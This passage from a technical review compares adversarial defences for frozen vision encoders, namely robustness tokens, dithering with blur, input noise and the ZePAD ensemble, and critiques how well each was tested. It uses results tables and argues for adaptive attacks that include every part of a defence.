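Some defences leave every weight of the encoder unchanged. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer and colleagues give the transformer ten extra input tokens alongside the image's patches. These tokens are the same for every image, and the defender learns them once and keeps them secret. If $r$ is the set of tokens and $f([r, x])$ the features that the frozen encoder computes with them, training maximises

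$$\cos\big(f([r,x]),\, f(x)\big) + \cos\big(f([r,x']),\, f(x)\big)$$

As with FARE, the goals are to preserve clean features and restore attacked ones. For the small DINOv2, ten tokens contain only 3,840 numbers, and training takes about 200 steps with eight images each. The table shows ImageNet accuracy, ADE20K segmentation scores, and the similarity between clean and attacked features for four sizes of DINOv2, first without the tokens and then with them.

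| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Similarity after an attack on features | Accuracy under PGD | Segmentation under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.0 → 78.5 | 0.09 → 0.93 | 0.0 → 31.9 | 2.8 → 24.6 |
| ViT-B | 83.4 → 83.1 | 0.05 → 0.92 | 0.0 → 50.0 | 3.1 → 23.4 |
| ViT-L | 85.5 → 84.2 | 0.06 → 0.89 | 0.3 → 62.9 | 4.5 → 21.2 |
| ViT-G | 85.2 → 85.6 | 0.12 → 0.89 | 0.3 → 63.1 | 4.7 → 23.3 |

These are large gains for so few numbers, with very little loss on clean images. The tokens were not trained against AutoAttack, but they still raised ViT-L's accuracy under it from 1.8% to 60.1%. On the base version of OpenCLIP, they raised the similarity after an attack from −0.02 to 0.86. Larger DINOv2 models kept more accuracy even though the tokens restored their features slightly less well, so similarity is again a poor guide to the damage.

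The main weakness is that the attacker in these tests never uses the tokens. Pulfer and colleagues call the attacks white-box because the attacker has all the encoder's weights, but the attacked images are made using the encoder without its tokens, so they are transfer attacks against the defended system. The training has the same limitation. In FARE, and in DeACL as Zhang and colleagues designed it, the attack adapts to the encoder as it changes. Here the attacked image $x'$ always comes from the original encoder, so the tokens learn to undo only attacks on the undefended system.

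An attacker who obtained the tokens could include them in the gradient computation and run PGD as usual. One who didn't have them could train substitutes as easily as the defender trained the originals. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that the attacker would still have to guess how many tokens the defender uses and in which layers. They did not test an attack with substitute tokens.

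### Dithering and blur

Another option is to process the image before it reaches the encoder. Belousov and colleagues use Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique that imitates many shades with only a few. The algorithm rounds each colour value to one of $K$ levels and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels it has not yet processed.

With $K = 3$, the levels are 0, 127.5 and 255. A value of 100 becomes 127.5, which is 27.5 too high, so the algorithm lowers the neighbouring pixels by a total of 27.5. If an attacker raises the value to 103, it also becomes 127.5, but the algorithm lowers the neighbours by only 24.5. Dithering thus scrambles the exact pattern of an attack without removing its effect on an area's average brightness.

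Belousov and colleagues then usually blur the result to smooth out the dots. The table shows DINOv2 ViT-S scores before and after SIA (the attack that averages over random transformations) with a budget of 3/255.

| Processing | Classification | Segmentation | Depth error | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89 → 0.39 | 79.3 → 21.3 | 0.55 → 4.11 | 84.5 → 0.6 |
| Blur only | 90.83 → 69.72 | 71.2 → 57.5 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 82.1 → 75.1 |
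| Dithering only ($K=3$) | 91.74 → 75.23 | 73.0 → 60.8 | 0.59 → 0.87 | 77.1 → 72.0 |
| Dithering and blur | 90.83 → 79.55 | 72.1 → 64.6 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 77.1 → 71.7 |

Dithering and blur together raise accuracy under attack from 0.39% to 79.55% and lower clean accuracy by about four points. Blur alone reaches 69.72% under attack with the same clean accuracy, so dithering adds only about ten points. For retrieval, blur alone works better than the combination, with or without an attack.

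Adding dithering to blur helps even less in PaliGemma. Under SIA, accuracy on yes-or-no questions rises from 71.0% to 87.9% with blur alone and to 88.0% with both. Accuracy on clean images also drops more than it does for DINOv2, falling from 72.7% to 56.8% on counting questions. Dithering without blur works better for those questions, with 62.9% accuracy on clean images and 55.9% under attack.

### Does the attacker know about the blur?

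Zhang and colleagues note that most early attempts to defend models by processing their inputs gave only a false sense of security. Attacks usually failed because the processing left them without a useful gradient, and they succeeded once the attacker accounted for the processing. Rounding, for example, has a gradient of zero wherever a tiny change to the input leaves the output unchanged, which is normally the case.

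Belousov and colleagues therefore tested an attacker who knows about the dithering. In each attack step, this attacker rounds the image to a few levels with some probability, then computes the gradient as if the rounding had not happened (a straight-through estimator). They tried five settings for the number of levels and two for the probability. In the worst case, accuracy with dithering and blur fell only from 79.55% to 77.33%.

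This attacker knows about the rounding but apparently not about the blur, since Belousov and colleagues describe only the rounding step in the attacker's loop. This fits the small drop in accuracy for blur alone, from 69.72% to 67.37%, where the attack simulated a rounding step that the defence didn't contain. The test therefore can't support their conclusion that blur is a second line of defence against an informed attacker.

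Blur is much easier to attack than rounding because it has an exact gradient. If $B$ is the blur, the attacker replaces $f(x')$ with $f(Bx')$ and runs PGD as usual. The gradient points towards changes that survive blurring. The blur in this study reduces stripes that repeat every two or four pixels to 5% of their strength or less. Coarser stripes keep more of their strength: 58% if they repeat every 14 pixels, the width of a DINOv2 patch, and 88% if they repeat every 28. Dithering roughly preserves such coarse patterns too.

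No one yet knows how much damage coarse patterns can do to DINOv2. If the encoder is sensitive mainly to fine patterns, the defence may hold up fairly well. Until someone runs the attack with the blur included, 77.33% is only an upper estimate of what the defence achieves.

The informed attack can also be weaker than the uninformed one. On undefended DINOv2, with ten levels and no blur, SIA left 2.1% accuracy without knowledge of the defence and 3.7% when it used that knowledge to round the image at every step.

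Malik and colleagues tested an even simpler defence for LLaVA, adding random noise to each image before ordinary CLIP encodes it. Even when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies, the defence raised scores under attack from near zero to the level of hardened encoders. The noise partly reverses the attack's effect on the features, raising the similarity between clean and attacked features from 0.53 to 0.71. But they recommend it only against attackers who don't know how the user processes the images, because the gains do not extend to fully adaptive attacks.

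### A defence without loss of accuracy?

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* claims to improve security without lowering clean accuracy. Its method, ZePAD, combines three encoders. Two are public encoders that the defender fine-tunes on attacked images, using class labels as well as features. The defender trains the third on clean local images. Each encoder has its own head, and the final answer gives more weight to the more confident ones. If a head's highest probability is $m$, its weight is proportional to

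$$m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

so a head that is 90% sure counts about six times as much as one that is 50% sure. The idea is that the third encoder will be most confident on clean images, and the other two on attacked ones.

The tests use 11 training methods, all with ResNet-18. For encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, ZePAD raised average accuracy under AdvEncoder's universal pattern from 22.4% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.0% to 73.1% on STL10. Average accuracy on clean images went from 93.34% to 93.57% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.63% to 82.51% on STL10.

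The claim of no loss is therefore nearly true on average but not in every case. Clean accuracy fell for 4 of the 11 methods on CIFAR-10 and 6 of the 11 on STL10. The largest loss was 3.83 points, for SupCon on CIFAR-10.

With other combinations of pre-training data and task, average clean accuracy rose by up to 32 points, but this compares three encoders, including one trained on the user's own images, with a single public encoder. The fairer baseline is the same three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning. The paper includes this comparison for a DINO encoder on photographs of animals:

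| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder alone | 85.0% | 35.5% |
| Three encoders, no adversarial fine-tuning | 90.8% | 59.4% |
| Full ZePAD | 91.7% | 74.7% |

In this case, adversarial fine-tuning had no drawback. But 24 of the 39 points that ZePAD gained under attack came from adding encoders that the attack had not targeted. The attacker in the main tests knows how the defender's public encoder was made, but computes the pattern without using the other two encoders or the weighting. An attack on all three encoders at once would be a better test of the defence.

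### What a convincing test needs

The published tests leave different gaps:

| Defence | Attacker uses the defended system | Attack on features | Attack through the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeACL on DINO | Apparently | Yes | Yes |
| FARE and Sim-CLIP in LLaVA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robustness tokens | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dithering and blur | Rounding only | Retrieval, captions and questions | Classification, segmentation and depth |
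| ZePAD, main tests | No | Yes | No |

When researchers test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works, they should include every part of the defence in the attack loop, including any extra tokens, blur or additional encoders. If the defence depends on a secret, they should also test an attacker who builds a substitute for that secret. Testing at several attack budgets, including some above the training budget, would show whether the protection weakens gradually or fails suddenly.

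Testing robustness on each task requires both an attack on the features and an attack through the task's head. The attack on the features can fail where the one through the head succeeds, as with DeACL. In practice, attacks through a large system can also miss changes that an attack on the encoder finds, as with undefended LLaVA.

Classification alone is too narrow a test for an encoder that many applications share. DeACL gave a small gain in classification under the strongest attack on STL10 but no similar gain in segmentation, and dithering worked better than blur for classification but not for retrieval.

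The loss of performance on unattacked images also needs to be reported separately for each task. On such images, FARE lowered LLaVA's caption score on COCO by 10%, but its accuracy on TextVQA, which requires reading text in pictures, fell from 42.9% to 31.0%. With Sim-CLIP it fell to 24.9%, a relative loss of 42%.
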